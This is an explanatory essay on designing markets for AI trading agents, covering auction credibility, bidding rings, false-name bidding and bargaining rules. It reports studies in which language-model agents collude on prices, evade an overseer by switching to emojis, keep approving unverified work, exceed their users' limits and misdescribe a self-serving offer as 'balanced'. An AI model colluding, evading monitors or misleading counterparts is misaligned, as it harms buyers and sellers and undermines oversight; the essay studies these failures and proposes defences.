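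Such favours do happen. Sirguiado and Xie report that an official in Huaihua, China, got more than 200 ineligible pupils into public primary schools between 2017 and 2020. Honest mistakes can be just as hard for families to spot. In Gothenburg, a new computer system miscalculated distances to schools in 2020 and produced nearly 450 incorrect assignments.

Sirguiado and Xie compare four ways of assigning school places: deferred acceptance, the Boston mechanism, top trading cycles, and a variant of deferred acceptance that gives up some stability to get more students into schools they prefer. They count a safe deviation only if it benefits at least one student, and call mechanism A more credible than mechanism B if B can be cheated safely whenever A can.

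| What students see | Deferred acceptance compared with the Boston mechanism | Deferred acceptance compared with top trading cycles and the efficient variant |
|---|---|---|
| The full assignment | More credible | More credible |
| Only their own place | More credible | Less credible |

When the full assignment is public, deferred acceptance is the only one of the four that leaves no safe deviation. Sirguiado and Xie believe most real systems are closer to showing students only their own place, in which case the ranking in the last column is reversed. A school authority that uses deferred acceptance could therefore become more credible by publishing more of the assignment, without changing its algorithm.

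Many schools break ties by lottery, and a student usually knows only her own number. Jon can't tell whether Kit got in through a better number or through favoritism in the office. When lotteries decide ties, deferred acceptance is no longer more credible than the other two mechanisms in the last column, even if the whole assignment is public.

### Testing the rules from outside

An outsider who can't see an operator's program may still be able to run it on made-up bids. In *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, Milionis and Pires (2026) work out how many such trials are needed to test whether a mechanism rewards honesty. In each trial, or *query*, the tester enters a bid for every bidder and sees who gets the item and what each pays.

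For honest bidding to be a dominant strategy when one item is for sale, raising a bid must never turn a win into a loss while the other bids stay the same. In the basic test of this rule, the tester picks a bidder at random, gives the others random bids, and compares the results of two different bids by the chosen bidder. If the lower bid wins and the higher one loses, the mechanism fails. Otherwise, the tester repeats the procedure with new bids.

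With *n* bidders, this takes roughly *n*/ε queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the share of all possible bid combinations whose results would have to change to make honesty dominant. Milionis and Pires also prove that no test can do substantially better. For ten bidders and a threshold of 1%, *n*/ε is 1,000, whereas there are more than 10²⁰ possible combinations if each bidder can bid any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $100.

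A first-price auction passes a test based only on who wins, and so does a platform that always reports a second bid $1 below the winner's. Milionis and Pires therefore give a further test that includes the payments. The platform would fail this test because it would charge Ana $89 for a bid of $90 and $99 for a bid of $100 against the same rivals, which a strategy-proof auction can't do.

A mechanism that rewards honesty never fails these tests, so a failure is conclusive, and anyone with the same access can repeat the queries that produced it. A pass means only that the mechanism probably isn't far from one that rewards honesty. Ruling out even a single violation takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of bidders. Thirty bidders with only two possible bids each already produce more than a billion combinations. The threshold for "far" also treats all combinations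 alike, so a platform that cheats only on the few that are common in practice could pass.

Ana can't run this test herself, because she controls only her own bid and might end up buying a bicycle with any bid she places in a live sale. A regulator or auditor would have to run it, with access from the operator. They would also need evidence that the program they test is the one that handles live sales, and that the bids in those sales come from real buyers.

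## Guarding against collusion and false identities

Under strategy-proof rules, a bidder acting alone can't gain by playing dishonestly, but two bidders acting together may. Suppose the last two agents in Ben's clock auction represent Ana and a rival who values the bicycle at $85, and the price starts at Ben's minimum of $60. If the rival's agent leaves at once, Ana pays $60 instead of $85. She could pay the rival $10 for leaving, and both would be better off at Ben's expense.

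Such deals are common among human bidders. *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2009) reports that auction markets figured in more than half of the criminal restraint-of-trade cases that the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division filed from 1982 to 1988.

### What an obvious mechanism rules out

A mechanism is *weakly group strategy-proof* if no group of participants can all end up strictly better off by jointly departing from honest play. Li proves that every obviously strategy-proof mechanism has this property.

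Suppose a group has a plan that makes every member better off. As the members carry it out, one of them, say Ana, is the first to depart from honest play. Until then, everything has happened as it would have if all the members were honest, so she could still get her honest result by staying honest. If she departs, she could get the better result the group planned. The best result of departing therefore beats the worst result of honesty, so honesty isn't obviously dominant and the mechanism isn't obviously strategy-proof.

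The theorem covers only what participants get from the mechanism itself. Ana's rival gets nothing from the auction whether his agent leaves at $60 or at $85, so the auction alone gives him no reason to help her. The $10 does, but it comes from outside the auction. Repeated sales can replace the cash, for example if his agent stays out today and hers stays out next week. The theorem also doesn't rule out a rival helping Ana for nothing, because it rules out only plans that benefit every member.

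### Why a clock can hold a ring together

Bidders who agree not to compete form a *bidding ring*. Marshall and the economist Daniel Graham had earlier worked out a scheme for running one. The members report their values to a coordinator, the member with the highest report bids as usual, and the others stay out. If that member wins and pays less in the auction than the second-highest report, the coordinator receives the difference. The coordinator pays every member an equal share of what it expects to collect.

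With values of $100, $85 and $70, Ana buys the bicycle for $60 and gives the ring $25. She spends $85 in total, as she would have in an honest auction, but Ben receives only $60 of it. The ring has in effect run its own second-price auction, so its members have good reason to report their values to it honestly.

A ring without such payments has to rely on the auction format to deter its members from cheating. Robinson (1985), in *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, showed that rings are stable in ascending auctions but not in first-price ones. In a first-price auction, Ana gains from the ring only if her agent bids low, say $60. The rival can then bid $61, take the bicycle and gain $24. In an ascending clock auction, if the rival's agent breaks the agreement and stays in, Ana's agent stays in too, so the rival can win only by paying more than $100, at a loss.

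Hinloopen, Onderstal and Treuren (2019), in *Cartel stability in experimental first-price sealed-bid and English auctions*, tested this with 144 students in groups of three. The students knew how much the item was worth to each member of their group, and the experimenters told them of a non-binding agreement that only the person with the highest value would bid. New groups formed after every auction. At least one of the other two students broke the agreement in 92% of first-price auctions and 68% of ascending ones. The price averaged 98% of the second-highest value in the first-price format but 58% in the ascending one, because groups that kept the agreement paid nothing. The ascending auction still gave the item to the person who valued it most more often (93% against 78%). When the same three people stayed together throughout, the agreement again broke down in 92% of first-price auctions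 and 68% of ascending ones.

Earlier experiments had found little difference between the formats. In *Collusion through Communication in Auctions*, Agranov and Yariv let bidders talk before sealed first-price and second-price auctions and send each other money afterwards, and very low prices were common in both. Hinloopen and colleagues point out that a sealed second-price auction differs from an ascending one because bidders can't react when someone cheats. In *Collusion in Unrepeated, First-Price Auctions with an Uncertain Number of Participants*, Leyton-Brown, Tennenholtz and colleagues construct a theoretical ring that works even in a single first-price auction, when outsiders don't know how many bids it has suppressed. A first-price format therefore makes simple rings less stable but won't stop a well-organised one, and it leaves Ana unable to check her agent's bid.

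### AI agents that keep prices high

Sellers can collude too. Ana's agent is right to accept any posted price up to $100, even if all the sellers' agents have colluded to charge $95.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence that language models collude. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each received both prices, its own sales and profit, and instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and their instructions didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a computer.

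Each unit cost 1 to make. If both firms charged 1.47, neither could gain in a single round by changing its price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. When the prompt mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, prices averaged 1.69. When it instead repeated that profit was important, prices were higher, and in some runs they exceeded the monopoly price. In a February 2026 test with this second prompt, GPT-5.2 charged an average of 1.79.

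Fish and colleagues traced part of the effect to fear of price wars. When they rewound finished runs to an early round and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set a substantially higher price. They also told agents to prefer early profits to later ones, which should make undercutting more tempting, but prices stayed at 1.69 and the agents wrote about price wars more often than before. A shopkeeper could easily give any of these instructions without intending to collude.

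Bidding agents were just as sensitive to the wording of their prompts. In repeated first-price auctions between two agents that value the item equally, competition should leave almost no profit. Agents told in their prompt that lower bids mean higher profits when they win made an average of 11.5% of the item's value per round, compared with 0.6% for agents told that higher bids win more often.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) let five GPT-4.1 sellers message each other while trading with five buyers for 30 rounds. The sellers had costs of $80, and the buyers valued each lot of metal at $100. In some sessions, another model read the sellers' messages, and the sellers were warned that colluders could lose their licence. In others, the sellers received a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission agents that didn't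 maintain healthy margins.

| Condition | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| Sellers can't send messages | $87.71 |
| Sellers can send messages | $90.52 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 |
| Messages, an overseer and pressure | $96.16 |

The effect of messages alone is uncertain because the margins of error for the first two prices overlap. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but with equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, any price from $80 to $100 would clear this market. Pressure has a much larger effect, though some of it may not be collusion, since an agent threatened with decommissioning might refuse to lower its price whatever the other sellers do.

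In Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs competed on price, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the cent. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices, which may help them coordinate without an agreement. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of shared work the same name.

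Agents also break their agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which three different models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

Removing the reward for collusion may not stop agents that have already learned to collude. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work and were rewarded for approving it. The agents kept approving unverified work after learning that the reward had stopped. When a new agent replaced one of the pair while the reward was still in place, the collusion formed again. Wiping the agents' memory ended it every time. The agents were doing a joint task, not trading in a market, so the result may not apply to collusion on prices.

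### One person with several names

One person can run any number of agents and bid under several identities, without the cooperation between people that a bidding ring needs. This is called *false-name bidding*, and it can be profitable even in auctions that are strategy-proof when each bidder has only one identity.

The standard example is the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction* (VCG), which extends the second-price auction to several items. Bidders report what each combination of items is worth to them, and the operator chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each bidder then pays for the loss they cause the others:

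payment = (highest total value the others could have had without this bidder) − (total value the others get with this bidder).

For a single bicycle, this is the second-price rule. Ana pays $85 because the bicycle is worth $85 to the rival, who would have had it without her.

Now suppose a front light and a rear light are for sale. Lena would pay $10 for the pair and nothing for one alone. Max would pay $8 for the pair. If both bid honestly, Lena wins and pays $8.

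Instead, Max sends two agents under different names. One bids $9 for the front light and the other bids $9 for the rear light. Their total of $18 beats Lena's $10, so both win. Without the first agent, the other bidders' winning bids would total $10, all from Lena. With it, they total $9, all from the second agent, so the first agent pays the $1 difference. The second agent pays $1 for the same reason. Max gets lights worth $8 to him for $2, a profit of $6. The seller receives $2 instead of $8, and the lights go to the person who values them less.

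If each agent had bid $10, Max would have paid nothing. But he would have risked overpaying, because someone else might have wanted a single light. If a third buyer had bid $9.50 for the front light, the $10 bids would still have won, but Max would have paid $9.50 for a pair worth $8 to him.

Two real people could use the same trick. Suppose each wants a different light and values it at $4. They lose to Lena if they bid honestly, but if each bids $9, each wins, pays $1 and gains $3, with no side payment. The VCG auction is therefore strategy-proof but not weakly group strategy-proof. By Li's proof, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can produce the same results here.

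In a second-price auction for one bicycle, Ana gains nothing by bidding under a second name. If she wins, she pays the next-highest bid, and adding another bid of her own can't lower it. If the best real rival bids $85 and her second agent bids $90, she pays $90 instead of $85. If the second agent bids above $100, which is what the bicycle is worth to her, it can only win her the bicycle at prices she should refuse.

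Max's trick works because Lena's first light adds nothing to her total and her second adds $10. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that false names can't help in a VCG auction if the other bidders' combined valuation is *submodular*, meaning that an extra item never adds more value to a larger bundle than to a smaller one. False names also can't help when the items are identical and each additional one is worth no more to a buyer than the last. A platform that sells bundles therefore has to consider this trick, unlike one that sells only single bicycles.

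*False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) studies a stronger form of false-name bidding, in which bidders wait for the result and then withdraw some of their false identities. Deposits that bidders forfeit on withdrawal would make this expensive, but they would also tie up honest bidders' money.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to charge a fee for each name. If the fee were above $3 per name, Max would lose money on his two agents. But Lena gains only $2 from the honest sale, so the fee would deter her as well.

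The platform could instead verify who is behind each agent and allow one bidder per person or organisation. Checking each agent's own identity isn't enough, since two correctly identified agents can have the same principal. Verification takes time and requires bidders to give up some privacy, and a determined cheat can still recruit a friend to bid. Russian auctions of oil and gas leases required at least two registered bidders. Marshall and Marx report that many auctions with exactly two bidders ended after a single bid, apparently because the only real bidder had registered twice or found a stand-in.

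The platform shouldn't necessarily publish the identities it has verified. Many bidding rings collect money only from the member who wins, so they need to know who that was. If the platform keeps the list of bidders secret, a member can win under a name the ring doesn't recognise and avoid paying the ring. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) finds that a ring which always lets its highest-value member win and shares out the whole gain is also vulnerable to members who join under several names.

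A strict rule of one name per person prevents these ways of cheating the ring, but keeping the winner's identity secret still makes it harder for the ring to collect. In 1985, a timber company that had won a rigged sale failed to hand over the logs it had promised, and the head of a company it had cheated became the government's main witness. Secrecy doesn't stop a ring that collects from its members before the auction, which should be easy for agents that can make payments. Secrecy also makes fraud by the operator harder to detect.

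A minimum price limits the damage without requiring anyone to detect the ring. If Ben's minimum is $80 instead of $60, the ring costs him $5 instead of $25. In the other auction, a minimum of $4 per light would leave Max with no profit. But a minimum can also prevent sales. With the $80 minimum, Ben would keep a bicycle he could have sold for $75. Someone also has to estimate what buyers will pay in order to set the minimum.

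Platforms can also limit what agents see of one another. In one American spectrum auction, bidders used the last three digits of very large bids to send signals. A rule requiring round numbers would have prevented this with almost no drawbacks. Closing private channels between competing sellers also has few drawbacks, but the agents tested by Fish and colleagues needed only to see each other's prices to collude. Hiding those prices would make it harder for buyers to compare offers, and a seller could still find them by sending an agent to shop. In a clock auction, the platform can hide when rivals leave. People would probably make more mistakes as a result, since they bid better in the Berlin experiment when they could see rivals leave, but the language models that Zhu and colleagues tested bid close to their values without this information.

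In *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, Klemperer (2002) suggests a hybrid called the Anglo-Dutch auction. A clock raises the price until two bidders remain. Each then makes a final sealed bid, and the winner pays what they bid. The sealed round gives a ring member a chance to break the ring's agreement. The drawback is that Ana's agent again has to guess what its last rival will bid.

If an agent in a clock auction joins a ring without its owner's permission, the owner can see from the log that the agent left too early. This check doesn't help Ben if the rival wanted his own agent to join. Ana and her rival can also forbid their agents from exchanging money or messages with other bidders, but agents that follow this rule may still learn to keep prices high.

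The remaining option is monitoring. In the double auction, the overseer lowered prices when the sellers were under no other pressure, but made almost no difference when the chief executive was pressuring them. After the overseer caught sellers colluding, the experimenters limited their messages to five characters, and some sellers switched to arrows and emojis.

A monitor that watches prices instead of messages can't be fooled this way, but it needs data on the sellers' costs. Identical prices prove little, because sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price if they were competing hard. Collecting this data is intrusive, and honest sellers will sometimes face accusations. The platform may also be the wrong party to do the monitoring, because it can profit from high prices too if it earns a percentage of each sale.

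## Setting the rules for two agents that bargain

If Ana and Ben are the only traders, they may prefer to let their agents bargain over the $40 surplus, because a posted price prevents some sales that both would have wanted.

The platform still chooses how the agents bargain. It can let them write freely, require binding offers in a fixed format, make them take turns in a strict order, or allow a single offer that the other side accepts or rejects.

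### Free conversation

Suppose Ana's agent writes that $85 could work with a lock included, and Ben's agent replies that this sounds great. It isn't clear whether they have a deal, or whether the lock is part of it. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) points out that a price in a free-form message may be a binding offer, a hypothetical one or a reference to the market.

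Albayaydh and Zhao encountered this problem in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*. Their software found 27 agreements in 30 free-form negotiations between copies of a small model. They read the other three transcripts and found that two contained agreements the software had missed. It missed one of these because an agent had written "ACCEPT" on the same line as the terms instead of on its own line. In the third transcript, an agent had made a counterproposal and accepted it in the same message.

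Language models are better at reading such transcripts. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used one model to extract the terms from thousands of negotiations and a model from another company to recheck 300 of them. The results matched on whether there was a deal in all 300, and on the payment in all but one of 276 deals. A wider search found four contracts in which an agent had entered the price per unit instead of the total.

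After a free-form conversation, Ana can check what she paid and whether it was within her mandate. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that bought an iPhone for $900 when its user had hoped to spend $500. The user could see that breach without reading the conversation. Ana can also read the transcript for false claims, or for a message that gave away her $100 limit. But if Ben insists that they agreed on $90, they have to argue about what a sentence meant.

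### Binding offers in a fixed form

Bergemann and colleagues solve this by separating binding offers from non-binding messages. In their simulated market, an agent makes, accepts or rejects an offer by calling a specific software function, and sends free text through another. Other functions let it look up past prices, wait or walk away.

Ana's log then shows every price, who proposed it and when. She can measure how quickly her agent conceded, which Bergemann and colleagues define as the share of its remaining gain that it gives up in a round. If the agent raises its offer from $70 to $80, it gives up $10 of the $30 it would have gained at $70, or a third.

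The clear record also makes it easy to catch an agent that accepts a losing deal. When a profitable deal was possible, the five models that Bergemann and colleagues tested broke their limits in fewer than 1% of negotiations. When none was possible, the agents should have walked away, but GPT-4.1 sold below its cost in 2.3% of negotiations, and in 11.5% when the buyer was OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Liang and Xu found that one side accepted a loss in 19.2% of negotiations between their weakest models and in none between their strongest. Newer models still sometimes do this. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing price in 8.9% of negotiations when it knew nothing about the other side's value or cost.

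A few lines of ordinary code can prevent these losses by blocking any acceptance above $100. The code should run on Ana's side so that the platform doesn't learn her limit.

### Taking turns

Under alternating offers, the log also shows whether both agents followed the turn order. Ana could judge the price against a benchmark that the economist Ariel Rubinstein derived in 1982.

Assume that each round of delay costs both sides 10% of what a deal is worth to them, so that a dollar of gain next round is worth 90 cents now. Let *x* be the share of the surplus that an agent can expect when it is its turn to propose. If the other agent refuses, it becomes the proposer and can expect *x* itself, but a round later, when that is worth only 0.9*x*. It will therefore accept any offer worth at least 0.9*x* now, and the proposer has no reason to offer more. The proposer keeps the rest:

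*x* = 1 − 0.9*x*, so *x* = 1/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.526.

The first proposer gets about $21 of the $40 surplus. If Ana's agent goes first, it offers $78.95 and Ben's agent accepts at once. If Ben's agent goes first, it asks for $81.05.

The two sides may not be equally patient. Let δ₁ be the fraction of a gain's value that the first proposer keeps when a deal comes one round later, and δ₂ the same fraction for the other side. The same reasoning gives *x*₁ = 1 − δ₂*x*₂ and *x*₂ = 1 − δ₁*x*₁, and therefore

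*x*₁ = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

Rubinstein's full theorem, stated in *Information Bargaining* (2025), adds that this is the only equilibrium in which neither side relies on threats it wouldn't carry out. Here is what the theorem predicts if Ana's agent goes first.

| Value Ana keeps per round | Value Ben keeps per round | Ana's gain | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | $21.05 | $78.95 |
| 90% | 80% | $28.57 | $71.43 |
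| 80% | 90% | $14.29 | $85.71 |
| 90% | 40% | $37.50 | $62.50 |
| 40% | 90% | $6.25 | $93.75 |

If Ana's agent comes back with a price of $85.71, she can't tell from this table whether it did well. The price is right if she loses 20% per round and Ben loses 10%, but almost $7 too high if both lose 10%. Even in that case, it would be right if Ben's cost were about $73 instead of $60. She doesn't know Ben's patience or his cost, and his agent has good reason to exaggerate both.

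Faster rounds shrink the advantage of going first, but the side that loses less per round still gets more. If both sides lose only 1% per round, the price is close to $80 whoever goes first. If Ana loses 1% and Ben loses 2%, she gets 67% of the surplus.

It is also unclear what patience means for software. A round between two agents may take seconds, and no buyer loses 10% of a bicycle's value in that time. Liang and Xu distinguish how much a principal really loses by waiting from how patiently the agent is prompted to act. In their experiments, both agents knew both figures. The experimenters' choices produced some of the variation in the split, and these figures accounted for 90% of that part, far more than who went first or how capable the model was. Ana could get a better price by making her agent act more patiently than she is, although the best setting varied with the model and with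 whether it was buying or selling.

Liang and Xu had AI models conduct 9,840 negotiations over wholesale contracts in which only the buyer knew how strong demand was. Theory predicts agreement after 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took almost three. When both sides lost 10% per round, the models captured 95% of the possible surplus before counting the cost of delay and 75% after. The split of the surplus depended on the vendor. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

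One design makes the offers easier to check. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes an agent that calculates its offers with conventional software, using Rubinstein's formula where it applies, and uses a language model only to write the accompanying messages. Ana could recalculate every offer based on the formula from the patience figures the agent used, but she would still have to ask where it got the figure for Ben.

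### Checking messages before delivery

Albayaydh and Zhao wrote the rules of alternating offers as constraints on messages in Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents. Under their rules, an offer has to state its turn number, the deadline, and the share of each *issue* (each thing the agents are dividing) that the sender wants for itself. An acceptance has to name the offer it accepts. There are four further rules:

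- The turn number of an offer is one higher than that of the previous message.
- For each issue, the shares that the two agents claim in their latest proposals add up to at most 100%.
- An agent may not make its offer worse for itself two turns in a row without stating a reason code.
- Nobody may change the deadline once the negotiation has begun.

Read literally, the second rule would block ordinary haggling. If one agent claims 70% of something and the other counters by claiming 50%, the claims add up to 120%. A platform would do better to require that each offer divide up no more than 100%. Under the third rule, if Ana's agent raised its offer from $70 to $75 and then to $80, it would have to give a reason for the second increase.

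A program between the two agents checks each message against these rules. If a message breaks a rule, the program returns it to the sender with an error notice so that the agent can correct it. If a message breaks no rule but may be a mistake, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its last one, the program marks it and delivers it. The program also logs every message and the result of every check.

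In a sealed-bid auction, only the auctioneer may receive bids before the close, the winner must pay the price the auction's formula requires, and each revealed bid must match the code its bidder sent earlier.

To test the bargaining rules, Albayaydh and Zhao had two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 points per unit and the second at 1, and the other did the reverse. The total is highest, at 400 points, when each agent gets all of the good it prefers. Splitting both goods evenly yields 300, or 75% of the maximum. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, each played 30 negotiations under each of three conditions. The table gives the average total in negotiations that ended in agreement, as a share of the maximum, with the standard deviation in brackets.

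| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B: agreements | Llama 3.1 8B: points | Llama 4 Scout: agreements | Llama 4 Scout: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 90% (about 97% after rereading) | 75.3% (10.2) | 93.3% | 76.1% (9.3) |
| Message rules, no checks | 100% | 75.8% (15.2) | 100% | 83.5% (6.6) |
| Message rules with checks | 100% | 78.2% (8.3) | 100% | 82.8% (5.8) |

The message rules raised Scout's average by about seven points, and adding the checks didn't raise it further. The checks made the smaller model's results much more uniform. Albayaydh and Zhao see the same effect in Scout, but with 30 negotiations, a drop in spread from 6.6 to 5.8 could easily be chance. The smaller model never did much better than an even split.

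The checks were also running in the auction experiment described earlier. Scout always bid its exact value of 90, while Llama 3.1 8B's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. None of these bids broke a rule, because the program doesn't have access to what the item is worth to the agent, and a wrong bid is still a valid message. The right bidder won all 60 auctions, so the outcomes didn't reveal the mistakes either.

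A further experiment, in which three agents, each with private costs, had to divide five tasks, failed. Only 24 trials ran before the experimenters used up their quota of model calls, and only one ended in agreement, at 52.2% efficiency. The planned comparison would have been meaningless anyway, because the code mistakenly gave the agents the same strict message format in every condition. The agents also had only six rounds to settle on an identical assignment. Albayaydh and Zhao had kept no transcripts, so they could only infer the causes from the code. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on whether such checks help three agents.

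Even with two agents, the program misses most of what makes a negotiation go badly. It can't detect whether an agent opened too generously, accepted too early or worked from a wrong estimate of its user's value. It would pass an even split of the two goods, which leaves 100 points unclaimed. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that it can't detect manipulation in ordinary language. Erdogan and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised GPT-5.1's share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected and got a better deal, but none of the rules compares what an agent says with what it offers.

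### A single offer

If Ben's agent may name only one price and Ana's agent may only accept or refuse it, Ana can check her agent as easily as she could with a posted price.

The drawback is that she is likely to get a worse price. In Rubinstein's model, the responder has power because it can refuse an offer and make the next one. Without the chance of a counteroffer, Ben's agent can ask for almost the full $100 if it knows her value.

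Recent models can take nearly all the surplus when they make the only offer. Erdogan and colleagues had ten models bargain with copies of themselves over a single item. With a limit of two messages, one agent names a price and the other answers. When both agents knew the buyer's value and the seller's cost, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when the buyer made it. When the agents knew only that a profitable deal existed, the sellers' shares were 68.8% and 27.4%. If the seller made the offer, Ana would pay about $99 if it knew her value and $88 if it didn't, so keeping her value secret would save her $11. A price cap would protect her even if her value leaked, provided that the platform had set the cap without knowing it.

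Allowing more messages made the split more even for most models. Erdogan and colleagues score an agreement from 0, when one side takes everything, to 1, for an equal split, and a 75–25 split scores 0.75. With full information, the average score for agreements between copies of GPT-6 Sol rose from 0.06 with two messages to 0.83 with six, and Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 0.24 to 0.92. Grok 4.7 was an exception, as its sellers still took 98.7% with six messages if they went first.

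Extra rounds can therefore get Ana a fairer price from many current models, but she can no longer check every decision by comparing one number with $100. If her agent refuses $88 to wait for a better offer, she has to judge whether it was reasonable to expect one.

### Which agent gets the better price

The study by Bergemann and colleagues at Yale shows how much the choice of model can matter. Five models from 2025 bargained in every pairing and in both roles over the same 600 product listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. A profitable deal was possible for 400 of the listings. The seller posted a price first, and the two then took turns for up to ten rounds. The prices in the table come from applying each model's average share as a buyer to Ana's $40 surplus.

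| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | What Ana would pay | Share of surplus as seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | $81 | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | $82 | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | $86 | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | $86 | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | $90 | 57.6% |

The gap is wider for some pairs of models. By the same conversion, Ana would pay about $75 if o3 bought for her from DeepSeek-V3, and $95 if Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from o3.

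o3 also closed the most deals in both roles, so its better prices didn't cost it sales. As a seller, it opened at three times its cost on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. For Ben's bicycle, that would be $182 against roughly $120 to $130. It then gave ground faster than any other seller. As a buyer, it gave ground most slowly. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave ground fastest as a buyer, ended its negotiations soonest, and got both the worst prices and the fewest deals.

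Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the strong sellers use the bargaining rounds to find out how much each buyer will pay. A buyer reveals this by conceding quickly. With only five models, the study can't prove that these habits caused the results, and the prompts had advised every agent to open aggressively. But *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) also finds that opening offers strongly predict final agreements.

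In a competition at MIT, people wrote prompts for agents that then met in more than 180,000 negotiations (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warm agents tended to do better, while aggressive ones sometimes got strong terms but more often ended without a deal. This may be compatible with the finding about o3, which opened aggressively but conceded quickly when it sold. An agent that copied only the aggressive opening might lose many sales.

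The more capable model does not always win, either. In Liang and Xu's experiments, Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the strongest models from OpenAI and Google.

Ana can't calculate such shares for her own purchase because she doesn't know Ben's cost. She could compare her agent's opening offer and concessions with those in other logs, but an unusual opening may be clever or foolish. A platform can measure bargaining skill properly only in simulations where it sets both the buyer's value and the seller's cost. Publishing those results by model and role would help Ana choose an agent, but it wouldn't help her judge a particular deal.

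### Bargaining over more than the price

The best argument for letting agents converse is that a sale can involve more than a price. Suppose Ben drives past Ana's home every day, so delivering the bicycle would cost him $5 and save her $20. Including delivery would increase the surplus by $15. Ana and Ben would lose this gain if Ben posted a price for the bicycle alone, or if their agents could exchange only prices.

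Agents that talk freely still miss much of what they could gain. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, tested five models on AgenticPay, a set of 160 simulated negotiations over products, meals, rides and flats. In every round, each agent wrote a message and attached a complete contract with a price and terms such as delivery time or lease length. They had a deal when both proposed the same contract. The agents failed to agree in only 0.6% to 8.2% of negotiations, but their contracts left 33% to 43% of the possible joint surplus unclaimed, depending on the model.

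The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3 out of 100. The score also penalises delay and uneven splits, so it isn't the share of surplus captured. A first-round deal that captured two-thirds of the surplus and shared it equally would score about 56.

AgenticPay had no version without conversation, so its results can't show how much conversation contributed. Other experiments had mixed results. In Albayaydh and Zhao's test with two goods, Scout found more of the available gains under the message rules than in free conversation, but the free-form agents also hadn't been prompted to look for such trades. When Liang and Xu removed the messages and left only numerical offers, their main findings held but the split between buyer and seller changed. The buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% for GPT-5 mini and fell for Google's two stronger models.

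Erdogan and colleagues provide the best evidence for conversation. Their agents traded bundles of goods, and each knew only its own values. When the message limit rose from two to twelve, GPT-5.1's gains increased by 30.6 percentage points of the maximum. When the agents already knew each other's values, the gains increased by only 2.8 points. Dialogue seems to make up for some missing information, but the higher limit also allowed more offers, and an agent can learn from offers without any conversation.

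A platform can keep most of these benefits if it adds fields for delivery, dates and other common terms to the offer form. Agents may then talk freely, but only the form is binding. For unforeseen terms, the form can include a text field that both sides must accept word for word. Ana would have to read that field, but not the whole conversation.

Without such a rule, an agent can hide a harmful clause in the conversation. Liu, Gu and colleagues tested this with a scripted buyer that offered the full asking price but slipped an extreme condition into its message, such as a right to refunds for a century. The two models acting as sellers consistently refused. The trial was small and used a fixed script, and an attacker that adapts its wording might do better.

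A mediator could search for good combinations of terms instead. Erdogan and colleagues had a third copy of the model propose a trade, which each side then privately accepted or refused. When the mediator had exact information about both sides' values, it came close to the maximum total gain with all four models tested, but direct negotiation did better when the mediator had less information.

Ana could easily check that a mediator's proposal is better for her than no deal. But the mediator would need her true value, and she might gain by understating it, because the proposal depends on what she reports. If the platform runs the mediator, she would also have to trust it not to favour Ben.

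## Designing a marketplace with many agents

On a large platform, Ana's agent has to find Ben before it can bargain with him. It searches hundreds of listings, chooses which sellers to approach, and competes with other buyers' agents. The platform sets the rules for all of this, including what the agents can see of one another and how they learn what their users want.

### A week of trading in one office

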